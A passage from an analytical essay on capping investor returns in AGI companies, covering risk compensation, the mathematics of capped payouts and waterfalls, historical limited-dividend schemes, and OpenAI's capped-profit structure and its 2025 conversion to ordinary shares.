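That difference matters less than it seems. Early investors are more willing to put money in if they expect to be able to sell, and whoever buys their shares takes over the risk. Lazonick and Mazzucato also say that public shareholders bear little risk because they can sell easily, but selling only transfers the risk, and the price may fall before the owner sells.

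Lazonick and Mazzucato also alternate between arguing that people should be rewarded for the risks they took and arguing that they should be rewarded for what they contributed. Taxpayers who fund a $1 million grant that leads to a new industry risk very little but contribute a great deal. They may have a strong claim to a reward, but because of their contribution rather than the size of their risk.

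Taxpayers can bear much larger losses when a government rescues a failing company. Trout notes that the prospect of a bailout limits what a company stands to lose and can make it less careful. Governments sometimes demand equity for taking on risk, as the United States did when it rescued the insurer AIG in 2008 and took a stake of nearly 80 percent.

Defenders of shareholders can argue that taxes already give the public its share. At the American corporate rate of 21 percent, a company making $12 trillion in annual profit would owe about $2.5 trillion, far more than governments have ever spent on AI research. New Statesman's *New Times* accepts this argument in theory but objects that it fails if the companies that gain most from innovation pay little tax. Lazonick and Mazzucato want such companies to pay something beyond normal taxes. In IFS's *The inclusive entrepreneurial state* (2022),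 Mazzucato again called for sharing the risks and rewards of innovation.

If an AGI company actually paid $2.5 trillion a year in tax, American taxpayers would get some return on the research grants they funded, but the girl in Azerbaijan would probably get none of the money. The tax argument therefore answers most of the taxpayers' claim, but anyone who makes it accepts that the public should share in the gains.

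### Claims too diffuse to measure

Nobody could work out exactly how much risk each of billions of claimants bore. Lazonick and Mazzucato admit that this is difficult even for the people involved in a single innovation. Calculating a separate share for every engineer and taxpayer would be foolish. But companies also pay dividends without measuring each shareholder's personal risk. The danger of extinction is one of the easier risks to deal with, because it falls on everyone and an equal payment would be roughly right.

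How much of the windfall could be justified as compensation for risk depends heavily on the size of that danger. To illustrate roughly, suppose the AGI company had raised $200 billion from investors who saw a 5 percent chance of success and so needed the 81x return worked out earlier, or about $16 trillion. Compensating everyone on Earth for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would take another $8 trillion. Even after a few trillion more for workers and taxpayers, about three-quarters of the company's $120 trillion would be left over, beyond what anyone's risk justified. If the chance of death were 1 in 100, investors and the public would together have a claim to $96 trillion, including $80 trillion for a danger that hardly anyone had agreed to.

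## How a cap on returns works

A company that doesn't want its investors to collect an entire AGI windfall can agree on a limit with them before it takes their money. Let V be what an investor's shares would pay without a cap, and let K be the most the investor may receive. The investor gets whichever is smaller:

investor's payout = min(V, K)

Someone else, such as a charity, gets the above-cap profits:

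charity's payout = max(V − K, 0)

The two payouts always add up to V. An investor who puts in $10 million with a 100x cap has a K of $1 billion. If V is $3 billion, the investor takes $1 billion and the charity takes $2 billion.

The charity's payout is the same as a call option's, a call option being a right to buy something at a fixed price. Someone with the right to buy these shares for $1 billion would use it only if the shares were worth more, and would gain the difference. An investor who accepts a cap has in effect bought ordinary shares and given the charity a call option on them.

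Options are worth more when outcomes vary more. Suppose one company is certain to return 50x and another has a 1 percent chance of returning 5,000x and otherwise returns nothing. Both return 50x on average. With a 100x cap, investors in the safe company still get 50x and the charity gets nothing. Investors in the risky company get only 1x on average, 98 percent less than they would without the cap, and the charity gets the other 49x.

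### The order of payment

Investment contracts often set out who gets paid in what order. People call this a waterfall because the money fills one claim before it spills over to the next.

Suppose a charity starts a small company that makes software for reading X-rays. The founder's aunt invests $1 million with a 20x cap when nobody knows whether the idea will work. Two years later, a venture fund invests $4 million with a 5x cap. Each can therefore receive up to $20 million, and each owns half the shares. The company also owes a bank $5 million. When someone buys the company, the money from the sale goes out like this:

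1. The bank gets the first $5 million.
2. The investors get their stakes back from the next $5 million, with $1 million going to the aunt and $4 million to the fund.
3. The investors split the next $32 million equally. This brings the fund to its $20 million cap and the aunt to $17 million.
4. The aunt and the charity split the next $6 million equally, which brings the aunt to $20 million too.
5. The charity gets everything else.

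| Sale price | Bank | Aunt | Fund | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $4m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 million | $5m | $1m | $4m | $0 |
| $30 million | $5m | $11m | $14m | $0 |
| $48 million | $5m | $20m | $20m | $3m |
| $500 million | $5m | $20m | $20m | $455m |

The caps make no difference at $30 million. At $500 million, they cost the aunt and the fund well over $200 million each.

The contract could instead give the aunt everything in step 4, in which case the charity would receive nothing until the sale price passed $45 million. The order of payment matters more in a large company. If investors had put in $200 billion with caps averaging 10x, and the contract paid them all first, they could collect $2 trillion before the charity received anything.

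### How much value lies above the cap

A 100x cap can reduce what venture investors receive, though the economist Luigi Zingales describes it as "almost infinite return" in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*. CFA Institute (2026) lists the frequency of 20x, 50x and 100x outcomes among the three things that determine how much cash a venture fund's investors end up with. According to Othman's *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020), Peter Thiel turned about $500,000 of Facebook shares into roughly $1.1 billion, a 2,200x return. A 100x cap would have left him with about $50 million.

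To estimate what a cap costs investors on average, we need to know how quickly large payoffs become rare. A common model is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum payoff m and a tail exponent a. The chance that the payoff exceeds some level x is

P(V > x) = (m/x)^a

If a is 1.5, a payoff ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. If a is 1.1, it is only about 13 times as rare, so very large payoffs contribute much more to the average. That average is a × m/(a − 1). The part of it above K comes from adding up the chances of exceeding every level beyond K, which gives m^a × K^(1−a)/(a − 1). Dividing this by the average gives the share of expected value above the cap:

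share above K = (m/K)^(a−1) / a

The table applies the formula to a cap of 100 times the minimum payoff. Its last column assumes that no payoff can exceed 60,000 times the minimum.

| Tail exponent a | Chance of exceeding the cap | Share of expected value above it | Share if payoffs stop at 60,000m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 160 | 57% | 39% |
| 1.3 | 1 in 400 | 19% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 6% |
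| 2.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

So a 100x cap could reduce investors' expected payout by very little or by more than half. To keep the same average payout, an investor would need about 7 or 8 percent more shares for the same money if a were 1.5, but about 2.7 times as many if a were 1.1.

The available data suggest that a is near the middle of this range. *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017) studied about 2,000 completed investments by funds backed by the European Investment Fund. About 70 percent of them lost money, while the 4 percent that returned more than 5x brought in almost half of the proceeds. Prencipe's estimate implies a tail exponent of about 1.45 for returns above 2.35x, which would put about 9 percent of the expected value above 100m, or between 5 and 14 percent within the margin of error. (Prencipe gives 2.45, which is the exponent of the probability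 density and is one higher.) Othman's data on 1,808 early-stage investments imply an exponent of about 1.3 and a share of 19 percent. But 1 percent of the profitable investments in those data returned at least 22x. If the Pareto pattern starts at 1x, that figure alone implies an exponent nearer 1.5 and a share of only 7 percent.

The Pareto model may not be right. A log-normal distribution, in which extremely large payoffs are rarer, fitted Prencipe's data about as well, and the sample had too few big winners to show which model was better. Othman rejected the log-normal because it implied that a return as large as that of the best investment in the sample, more than 100x, was virtually impossible.

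More data on ordinary start-ups would help little in estimating the cost of a cap on an AI company, because none of the companies in these samples built AGI and that cost depends mostly on how likely AGI is and how much of the gain the company could keep. The last column of the table also shows how much the result can depend on absurdly large payoffs. With an exponent of 1.1, the share above the cap falls from 57 to 39 percent once we rule out returns above 60,000x. Even a 60,000x return would require the company in the earlier example to earn a tenth of world output. If the exponent were 1 or less, the average return would be infinite and any cap would remove nearly all of it. Othman points out that any start-up would then be worth buying at any price, which nobody believes because no start-up can pay an infinite return.

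An investor who can't estimate how likely or how large extreme returns would be may reasonably ask for a better price in exchange for accepting a cap, unless they were relying only on returns below the cap.

### Choosing the terms

A cap can limit either the return multiple or the annual return. A cap on the multiple gives investors a reason to want their money early, because the same multiple is worth far more after five years than after 20. An annual limit compensates them for waiting. At 20 percent a year, it would allow 6.2x after ten years and 38x after 20. But an annual limit works poorly for risky companies, since a start-up that succeeded after two years could pay only 1.44x. The start-up with a 5 percent chance of success and a break-even multiple of 81x would need a limit of about 55 percent a year over ten years.

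A compromise is to start with a multiple and let it rise. If a cap starts at K₀ and rises by a rate g each year, then after t years it is

K = K₀ × (1 + g)^t

A 100x cap that rises 20 percent a year reaches about 619x after 10 years and 3,834x after 20. An investor who received the maximum would have earned 90 percent a year over 10 years, or 51 percent a year over 20.

Some increase in the cap is easy to defend, because $1 billion in 20 years is worth less than $1 billion now. If investors require a return of 15 percent a year, a cap that rises by 15 percent a year is worth the same to them however long they wait. A cap that rises by 20 percent a year gains about 4 percent in value to them with each year of delay, so they may prefer the company to pay them later.

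A rising cap can also overtake the value of an investor's shares. Suppose the shares are worth 400x their cost after five years, when the cap has reached 249x. If the company then grows by 10 percent a year, the shares will be worth 709x in year 11, but the cap will be 743x. The charity would receive a great deal if the shares were sold in year five, but nothing if they were sold in year 11.

The contract must also specify which money counts toward the cap. If only the company's payouts count, an investor can get around the cap by selling shares. Suppose the investor who put in $10 million sells the shares for $500 million. If the buyer gets a new 100x cap based on that price, the limit on those shares rises from $1 billion to $50 billion, although the company has received no new money. If the buyer takes over the old limit, a sensible buyer will pay no more than $1 billion minus whatever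 the company has already paid on the shares. Keeping the old limit preserves the cap but makes the shares harder to sell as payouts approach it.

The limit can apply to each investor or to the company as a whole. OpenAI negotiated its caps in advance with each investor, which let it offer higher multiples to people who invested when the risks were greater. But individual caps don't limit the total owed to investors, because each time the company raises money, it adds another claim that may come ahead of the charity's. A limit for the whole company would avoid this, but later investors might refuse to join if earlier ones had already used up most of it.

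### Incentives near the cap

Investors far below the cap want the company to become more valuable. Investors who have reached the cap gain nothing from further growth but can still lose money. Suppose investors own all of a company worth $1 billion and have a combined cap of $1 billion. The company can take a bet that is equally likely to leave it worth $500 million or $3 billion. Its average value would rise to $1.75 billion, but the investors' average payout would fall from $1 billion to $750 million, so they would vote against the bet, as a lender would.

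The charity may have the opposite problem. If it holds only the right to above-cap profits, it gets nothing from the company at its present value. It would gain $400 million on average from a bet with a 10 percent chance of making the company worth $5 billion and a 90 percent chance of destroying it, even though the bet would halve the company's average value. This is a worrying incentive for a charity that is supposed to keep the AI company it controls from taking reckless risks.

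One remedy is to give the charity some of the capped shares as well. If it owned half of them, it would have $500 million to lose and would turn down the destructive bet. The company could also let investors keep 1 percent of whatever they earn beyond the cap. The investor with $10 million in the company that earns a tenth of world output would receive about $7 billion of the $600 billion instead of $1 billion, and would always gain something from further growth.

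Supporters of caps can also argue that weaker incentives might be welcome in a company close to AGI, because its investors would have less reason to demand that it move faster or spend less on safety. This is a sensible argument about investors who have reached their cap, but those well below it may push just as hard as ordinary shareholders.

### Taking profits another way

A cap on investment returns does not limit what an investor earns by selling to the company. Suppose a cloud provider has invested $1 billion, has already received its maximum of $10 billion, and supplies $20 billion of computing a year. Overcharging by 10 percent would bring it another $2 billion a year, all of which would otherwise go to the charity. Managers who own capped shares can do something similar by raising their own salaries.

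Insiders can overcharge ordinary companies too, but the other shareholders lose money when that happens and so have a reason to object. Near the cap, investors lose nothing by staying quiet, so the charity has to notice the high price and be able to refuse it. Refusing is difficult if only a few suppliers can provide enough computing.

Lenders can also disguise profits as interest. Community interest companies (CICs) in the UK, which must use most of their profits for a community's benefit, can take out loans whose interest depends on how well the company does. *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (CIC Regulator, 2013) gives the example of a company that borrows £150,000 and promises the lender 25 percent of its turnover. The lender would receive £12,500 on turnover of £50,000, but £500,000 a year if turnover grew to £2 million and nothing limited the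 interest. The UK therefore caps such interest separately, and since 2014 the cap has been 20 percent of the loan.

A well-written contract can deal with much of this. It can count all profit-linked payments towards the cap, and require approval from people with no financial stake for pay and any purchases from investors. At OpenAI, only board members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. The *Community Interest Companies Guidance* requires directors' pay to be reasonable and transparent, and lets the regulator step in if it seems too high. These rules can stop obvious abuse, but no rule can determine exactly what a unique computing contract or a leading researcher is worth.

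### Pressure to lift the cap

Investors have much more to gain from removing a cap after a company succeeds than they gave up by accepting it. In the Pareto model with an exponent a of 1.5, a minimum payoff of $10 million and a cap K of $1 billion, the profits above the cap are worth $2 million on average at the outset. If the investor's shares reach $1 billion, the average profit above the cap rises to K/(a − 1), or $2 billion, which is a thousand times as much.

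By then the company may also need the investors more. If it wants another $50 billion for computing, they can refuse to provide it unless the company removes the cap. In the Harvard Law Review, *Developments in the Law* describes Microsoft as OpenAI's powerful "investor-supplier" and says that Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated after the nonprofit's board fired him. That dispute was not about the cap, but it shows how hard it can be for a board to resist people whose money and work the company depends on.

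People can have reasons other than greed for wanting to change a cap. Those who set it may have misjudged how much money the company would need, and if the company goes bankrupt, a charity entitled to all profits above the cap gets nothing. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reported that when Altman proposed dropping OpenAI's caps in 2025, the reason given was that they had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate.

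Treating the cap as an option suggests a fair way to handle such requests. The charity owns the option, so investors who want it should pay what it is worth, perhaps by giving the charity ordinary shares. An independent valuer could estimate the price, although the estimate would depend on the same tail that nobody can measure. The charity could instead promise never to sell, but it would then have to let the company fail if investors refused to fund it with the cap in place.

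### Limited dividends in New York housing

Governments have limited investors' returns for at least a century, usually giving them something in exchange. In 1926 New York passed a law for companies that built low-rent apartments. According to Halbert, in *The Better Homes Manual*, they could pay shareholders no more than 6 percent a year, and had to lower rents if they earned enough to pay more. The state exempted them from its taxes, and some could use eminent domain, the power to force owners to sell their land. Shareholders supplied a third of the money for each project, and bondholders supplied the rest at 5 to 5.5 percent. The shareholders' maximum return was thus only slightly higher than a lender's, which could make sense for a low-rent building exempt from state taxes.

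A similar New York law still sets a limit of 6 percent (FindLaw, *Limited return on capital and debentures*). If a company misses a payment, it can make up the difference later, but without interest. Someone who invested $1 million and received nothing for three years could collect the missing $180,000 in a good year. The limit doesn't move with interest rates, so a 6 percent return can be attractive when bonds pay 3 percent and unattractive when they pay 8. A bill introduced in the New York Assembly (2025) would let certain limited-profit housing companies pay more than 6 percent.

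New York also gradually made it easier to leave such schemes. In 1955 it created the Mitchell-Lama programme, which offered subsidies in return for limits on profits and prices. Owners originally had to stay for 35 years. Scofield, Combs and Barr (2022) explain that the state cut this to 15 in 1959 to encourage construction, and that owners can now leave after 20. Many left as land became more valuable. New York City had about 149,000 Mitchell-Lama homes at the peak in the 1980s and later lost more than 30,000 of them, according to The New York Sun's *Increasingly, Mitchell-Lama Beneficiaries Are Opting Out*. One would expect this if owners most value being free of a limit when it costs them most. But leaving didn't breach the original deal, since the state had allowed it in order to get the homes built.

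The owners who stayed could have the opposite problem. Cadman Towers, a Mitchell-Lama co-op in an expensive part of Brooklyn, had a $62 million mortgage coming due and millions of dollars of overdue maintenance. The Real Deal's *City converts Mitchell-Lama co-op unable to finance repairs* (2024) reported that residents had little equity to borrow against because the law limited apartment resale prices. A cap can be affordable for the original investors and still leave a company short of money decades later.

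### Dividend limits on community companies

CICs used to face two limits on dividends. They could pay shareholders no more than 35 percent of their profits, and the yearly dividend on each share could be no more than 20 percent of what the company had originally received for it. Even an investor who received the maximum every year for 20 years would have collected only four times that amount, far too little to justify investing in a company with a 5 percent chance of success.

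The 20 percent limit also made shares hard to sell. Even if a £1 share became much more valuable, its buyer could receive only 20 pence a year. The CIC Regulator consulted investors, community companies and others, and 22 of the 38 who responded found the double limit too cumbersome. Some investors said they avoided CICs because of it, while organisations close to the co-operative movement tended to defend it. The regulator also noted that nearly every CIC that had paid a dividend had miscalculated it.

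The case that the limit was too low is weaker. An earlier increase to 20 percent had not persuaded more CICs to issue shares, and one respondent thought the lack of a tax break mattered more. The regulator concluded that another increase would not help and that the limit should be removed. The CIC Regulator's *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* announced that this limit was removed from October 2014, while the 35 percent limit stayed.

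The two limits have very different effects on a windfall. In one of the regulator's examples, four founders each own a £1 share in a company that makes £2,858, of which it may pay out £1,000. Under the 20 percent limit, each founder could receive 20 pence. Without that limit, each could receive £250 a year, or 250 times their investment. A rule that reserves 65 percent of profits for the community guarantees it a share of any success, but does not cap what an investor can make. Under such a rule, shareholders in an AGI company with profits of $12 trillion could still take $4.2 trillion a year.

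CICs are much better protected against pressure to remove the limits altogether than a company that can rewrite its cap with only its investors' agreement. They can't turn into ordinary companies, and the regulator needed new legislation to abolish the 20 percent limit.

### Why utilities can earn less than start-ups

Regulators of American utilities decide what return investors should earn and set customers' prices to match. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 6.5 percent return for a gas company that had asked for at least 8 percent. Federal regulators had applied that rate to the $33.7 million they counted as invested in the company's interstate business, cutting its annual income from at least $5.8 million to about $2.2 million.

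The Court held that shareholders should earn about as much as they would from other businesses with "corresponding risks", and enough for the company to keep attracting capital. This is close to the return investors need. Hope's investors didn't need a high return, because the company had established customers and a good supply of gas, and its regulators considered it a business "whose risks have been minimized". Good bonds in the industry were paying about 3 percent.

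At 6.5 percent a year, $1 grows to about $1.90 in ten years. That may be enough for someone who is nearly certain to get it. If the start-up with a 5 percent chance of success could pay only 1.9 times the original investment, its investors would get back less than 10 cents on the dollar on average. The utility's customers also absorb many of the losses that a start-up's investors would bear. They usually have nowhere else to buy gas or electricity, and under many pricing systems they pay for any investment that was sensible when it was made, even if it proves useless.

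This protection is incomplete. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court let Pennsylvania stop two electricity companies from charging customers for nuclear plants they had sensibly planned but never built. The Court ruled this way partly because the roughly $35 million that one company, Duquesne, had spent was only about 1.9 percent of the investment on which it earned a return, and regulators had already allowed its shareholders 16.14 percent a year. But the Court warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it arbitrarily switched between pricing methods in a way that made investors bear the losses from bad investments and miss the gains from good ones.

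Investors in a successful AGI company could make a similar complaint. If they had invested despite a high chance of losing everything, and the government then limited their return to 6.5 percent a year on their original stake, they would have taken the risk of backing a start-up but earned only what a utility's investors earn. The Court's warning was about utility prices, so it wouldn't necessarily protect them, but the unfairness would be much the same.

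Hope's history suggests how a government could avoid this. Its owners had invested long before federal regulation and had already earned back their money nearly seven times over. The regulators let them keep those profits and limited only the company's future earnings. A government could likewise let AGI investors collect the multiple that their original risk justified, and apply a utility's return only after that, once the company had become as safe as a gas supplier with no competitors.

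## OpenAI's capped-profit structure from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 and paid for its research with donations. By 2017 they had begun to worry that AGI would cost far more than donors would give. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could raise money from investors. It called the company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could profit from it only up to a limit.

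### The terms announced in 2019

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The nonprofit transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new partnership, according to a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

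OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a multiple it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It would negotiate a cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. The nonprofit would own everything above the caps. If OpenAI succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

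Investors also took on a risk that ordinary shareholders don't face. They had to agree that OpenAI's charter, its statement of purpose, came before their returns, even if this cost them their whole stake. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors then got nothing. Because OpenAI could succeed and still decide on principle not to pay them, it was reasonable for investors to want a higher multiple.

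The nonprofit's control was less complete than the announcement suggested. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found that major decisions, including changes to the structure, payments to partners and any merger, needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital. After investing $1 billion in July 2019, Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the capital, which gave it an effective veto. In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

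### The light cone and the spirit of a donation

In a 2019 interview with TechCrunch, later recounted by Benzinga, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to make revenue and no idea how it might do so. He said the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return.

Altman also said in that interview that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have all of it. In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach. The remark was grandiose, but it explains why OpenAI wanted a cap.

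OpenAI's investment documents warned that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because investors could lose everything and it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019 said investors understood that "they should never expect a profit".

The comparison with a donation is imperfect, since the $38 million Musk gave would have carried a right to as much as $3.8 billion if he had invested it in the first round. But the warning and the high multiple are consistent if investors thought they would probably lose their money and wanted a large payoff in case they didn't.

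### The caps that investors received

For years outsiders knew little about the later caps. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that Microsoft was not in the 100x round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. Musk's lawyers later said that OpenAI had kept the figure out of its announcement at Microsoft's request. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits by then, apparently meaning the cap for new investors. Evidence from the lawsuit has since supplied the figures:

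| Investment | Amount | Cap | Return multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, first round | $20 million | $2 billion | 100x |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20x |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6x |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6x at first |

The Microsoft figures come from the court's ruling and support Altman's remark about single digits. The Michigan figures come from a trial exhibit, described by The Next Web, that lists the university's "target redemption value" as $2 billion. Michigan would reach its cap at that amount, although some news reports treated it as the stake's value.

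Microsoft's three caps add up to $92 billion, which Musk's lawyer described to Nadella as the company's target. That sum was therefore the most Microsoft could receive before the annual increases began, and it is weak evidence of how much Microsoft expected or needed.

Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers said Altman had told Microsoft's chief technology officer in November 2018 about returns "capped at $500B". Heath took this as the limit on returns from Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. It looks more like a limit for OpenAI as a whole, because Altman added that anything beyond $500 billion would go to the nonprofit. The deal Microsoft signed in 2019 capped its returns at $20 billion.

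Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and called it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing.

### Who came before the nonprofit

If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the capital in 2019, other investors had put in about $176 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) accounts for $120 million of this: $20 million from Michigan and $50 million each from Khosla Ventures and a fund tied to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. If all $176 million had a 100x cap, the investors other than Microsoft could receive up to about $18 billion.

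Employees had a far bigger claim. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a digest of the court filings, lists a company that held employees' stakes and could receive up to $150 billion under the 2023 terms. Musk's lawyers described a total of $261 billion as money for outside investors, but that total appears to include the employees' share, since adding $150 billion to Microsoft's $92 billion and the first round's $18 billion gives $260 billion.

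The court's ruling gives the partnership's cap as "north of $250 billion" in its account of 2019. The testimony behind that figure may have referred to the later total, since Microsoft and the first-round investors could claim only about $38 billion in 2019. Otherwise, employees or investors who had yet to join must have had rights to more than $200 billion from the start.

The 100x cap, which attracted most of the criticism, covered only about 7 percent of the total that investors and employees could receive before the nonprofit collected its above-cap profits. More than half of that total, $150 billion, was for employees. They had contributed their work and perhaps risked their careers, but the risk of losing capital can't justify paying them that amount.

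The order of payment is less certain. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Michigan was to be paid before Microsoft. Semafor reported in January 2023 that Microsoft would take 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, after which Microsoft would get 49 percent, other investors 49 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent. According to the filing quoted by Heath, which gives the same 49 and 2 percent shares, this split would last until investors had received their $261 billion.

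The nonprofit had a right to all profits above the caps, which is left out when people sometimes describe it as having owned 2 percent of OpenAI. If investors and employees received 98 percent of profits until they had collected $261 billion, the nonprofit would have received $5.3 billion of the roughly $266 billion paid out by then. It would then have received all further profits, apart from any owed to Microsoft because of an increase in its cap.

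The value of the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps depended almost entirely on how large OpenAI became. A company distributing $20 billion a year would need 13 years to pay out $266 billion, even if no cap rose. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Chicago Booth that on first hearing of the cap "we thought the nonprofit was never going to get any money". But if OpenAI built AGI and earned a tenth of world output, or $12 trillion a year, it could pay out $266 billion in about eight days. The nonprofit would then receive nearly 98 percent of the first year's profit and all of the next year's.

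### Whether 100x was a plausible price for the risk

The first investors accepted a 100x cap on their returns, so they did not need the prospect of anything higher to invest. It is harder to say whether they would have invested under a lower cap.

The table uses the break-even multiple to give a rough estimate of the minimum probability an investor had to assign to reaching their cap, if they wanted a return of 15 percent a year and expected to receive nothing otherwise. The last row includes the first increase in Microsoft's cap, in January 2025.

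| Cap | Paid after 5 years | Paid after 10 years | Paid after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| 20x | 10% | 20% | 82% |
| 6x, fixed | 34% | 67% | impossible |
| 6x, rising as in the 2023 deal | 16% | 13% | 9% |

In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees, no commercial product and no plan for one. It hoped to create safe AGI first, which could easily have taken 20 years, and then work out how to earn a return. An investor who put the chance of success at less than 16 percent would have found even a 100x return too low on purely financial grounds. Investors who took seriously the warning about money after AGI would have wanted even more.

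The first-round investors could reach their cap without OpenAI building AGI. If they were among the first to be paid, OpenAI could pay them in full by distributing about $18 billion, which a successful software company might manage over several years. For an investor who thought OpenAI had a 10 percent chance of doing that within ten years, the cap was two and a half times the multiple needed to justify the investment.

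TechCrunch argued in March 2019 that a 10x or 20x cap might have achieved many of the same goals as OpenAI's higher one, and compared OpenAI's promise to "great terms on Martian real estate". Microsoft's agreement to a 20x cap four months later seems to support this. However, Microsoft was also buying the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and a licence to sell its technology. A university endowment got neither. To justify investing at 20x over ten years, it would have needed to believe that OpenAI had a 20 percent chance of success, which was a lot to expect when the laboratory had no idea how it would make money.

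Some of the first backers might have accepted less than Michigan. OpenAI called its investors "mission-aligned", and one was Hoffman's charitable foundation, which could have treated its investment as partly a gift. The 100x cap was therefore plausible compensation for the risk, though all the investors would probably have accepted a lower one. A 20x cap would have cut the first round's maximum payout from about $18 billion to $3.5 billion. The difference is small compared with an AGI windfall, but it would have helped the nonprofit if OpenAI had become just a large, profitable company.

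### The cap that rose by 20 percent a year

OpenAI's caps on investor returns fell from 100x to 20x and then to 6x by March 2021, as the company had said they would. Although ChatGPT had attracted 100 million users in two months by January 2023, Microsoft's cap that month was again 6x, and this time it would rise every year.

The Economist reported in 2023 that the 100x cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The court's ruling later confirmed the rate and the date but mentions the increase only for Microsoft's $10 billion. GeekWire reported from the trial that a footnote in a memo to Microsoft's board showed the increase, which could roughly double the $92 billion return within four years. If all three caps rose, the total would reach $191 billion after four increases, which matches that estimate. If only the $60 billion cap rose, the total would be $156 billion. The exhibit lists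 Michigan's maximum at exactly 100 times its investment, which suggests that the first round's cap stayed fixed, though the exhibit may just give the original terms.

Some increase in the cap can be justified. A fixed 6x return equals 43 percent a year if it is paid after five years but only 9 percent a year if it is paid after 20, so Microsoft would have had good reason to press OpenAI for early profits, which is pressure a safety-minded nonprofit should want to avoid. But raising the cap by 15 percent a year would have been enough for an investor who required a 15 percent annual return.

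An increase of 20 percent is harder to reconcile with the idea that returns should match risk. According to the court, Microsoft could have received up to 31 times its 2023 investment by January 2033, but only 20 times its 2019 investment, even though it invested the later money after ChatGPT's release, at a much smaller risk of losing it. Bargaining power is a more likely explanation, because OpenAI wanted $10 billion and few companies could provide both that much money and the computers to spend it on.

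The higher rate also made it much less likely that the nonprofit would benefit from ordinary success. The first increase alone added $12 billion to Microsoft's cap. Because Microsoft was entitled to 49 percent of profits, OpenAI would have had to distribute nearly $25 billion that year to keep the amount still owed to Microsoft from growing, and more in each later year. By May 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue had only reached about $25 billion, before costs.

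If OpenAI had built AGI, the increase would have mattered far less. Microsoft's $60 billion cap would have reached about $446 billion by January 2035, which a company making $12 trillion a year could pay in two weeks. The nonprofit would still have received nearly all of the windfall, which Altman had said no single group of investors should have.

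## How OpenAI's caps were replaced by ordinary shares

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its investors' capped claims into ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps. In return it received about a quarter of the company and a warrant that could bring it more shares later.

OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with much less. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The announcement did not mention the caps. In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get shares worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the plan, puts that stake at 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used.

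On 5 May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan. The nonprofit would stay in control, but OpenAI would remove the caps. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year. They obtained 20 concessions, mostly about governance and safety, and agreed not to object. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

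OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the new division of the company:

| Holder | Share of the company | Approximate value in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent if recent funding rounds had not diluted its stake.

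Microsoft gained a great deal from the exchange. Under its old contracts, the most it could have received in October 2025 was between $104 billion and $110 billion, depending on how many of its caps rose by 20 percent in January 2025. Its new shares were already worth more. That maximum would have kept growing, reaching about $478 billion by January 2035 if the cap on its 2023 investment was the only one that rose. But to an investor who required a 15 percent annual return, even a guaranteed payment of $478 billion in 2035 would have been worth only about $132 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI might not have been able to pay it. If OpenAI built AGI and came to be worth $120 trillion, Microsoft's 27 percent would be worth about $32 trillion before any further dilution.

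### What the warrant could add

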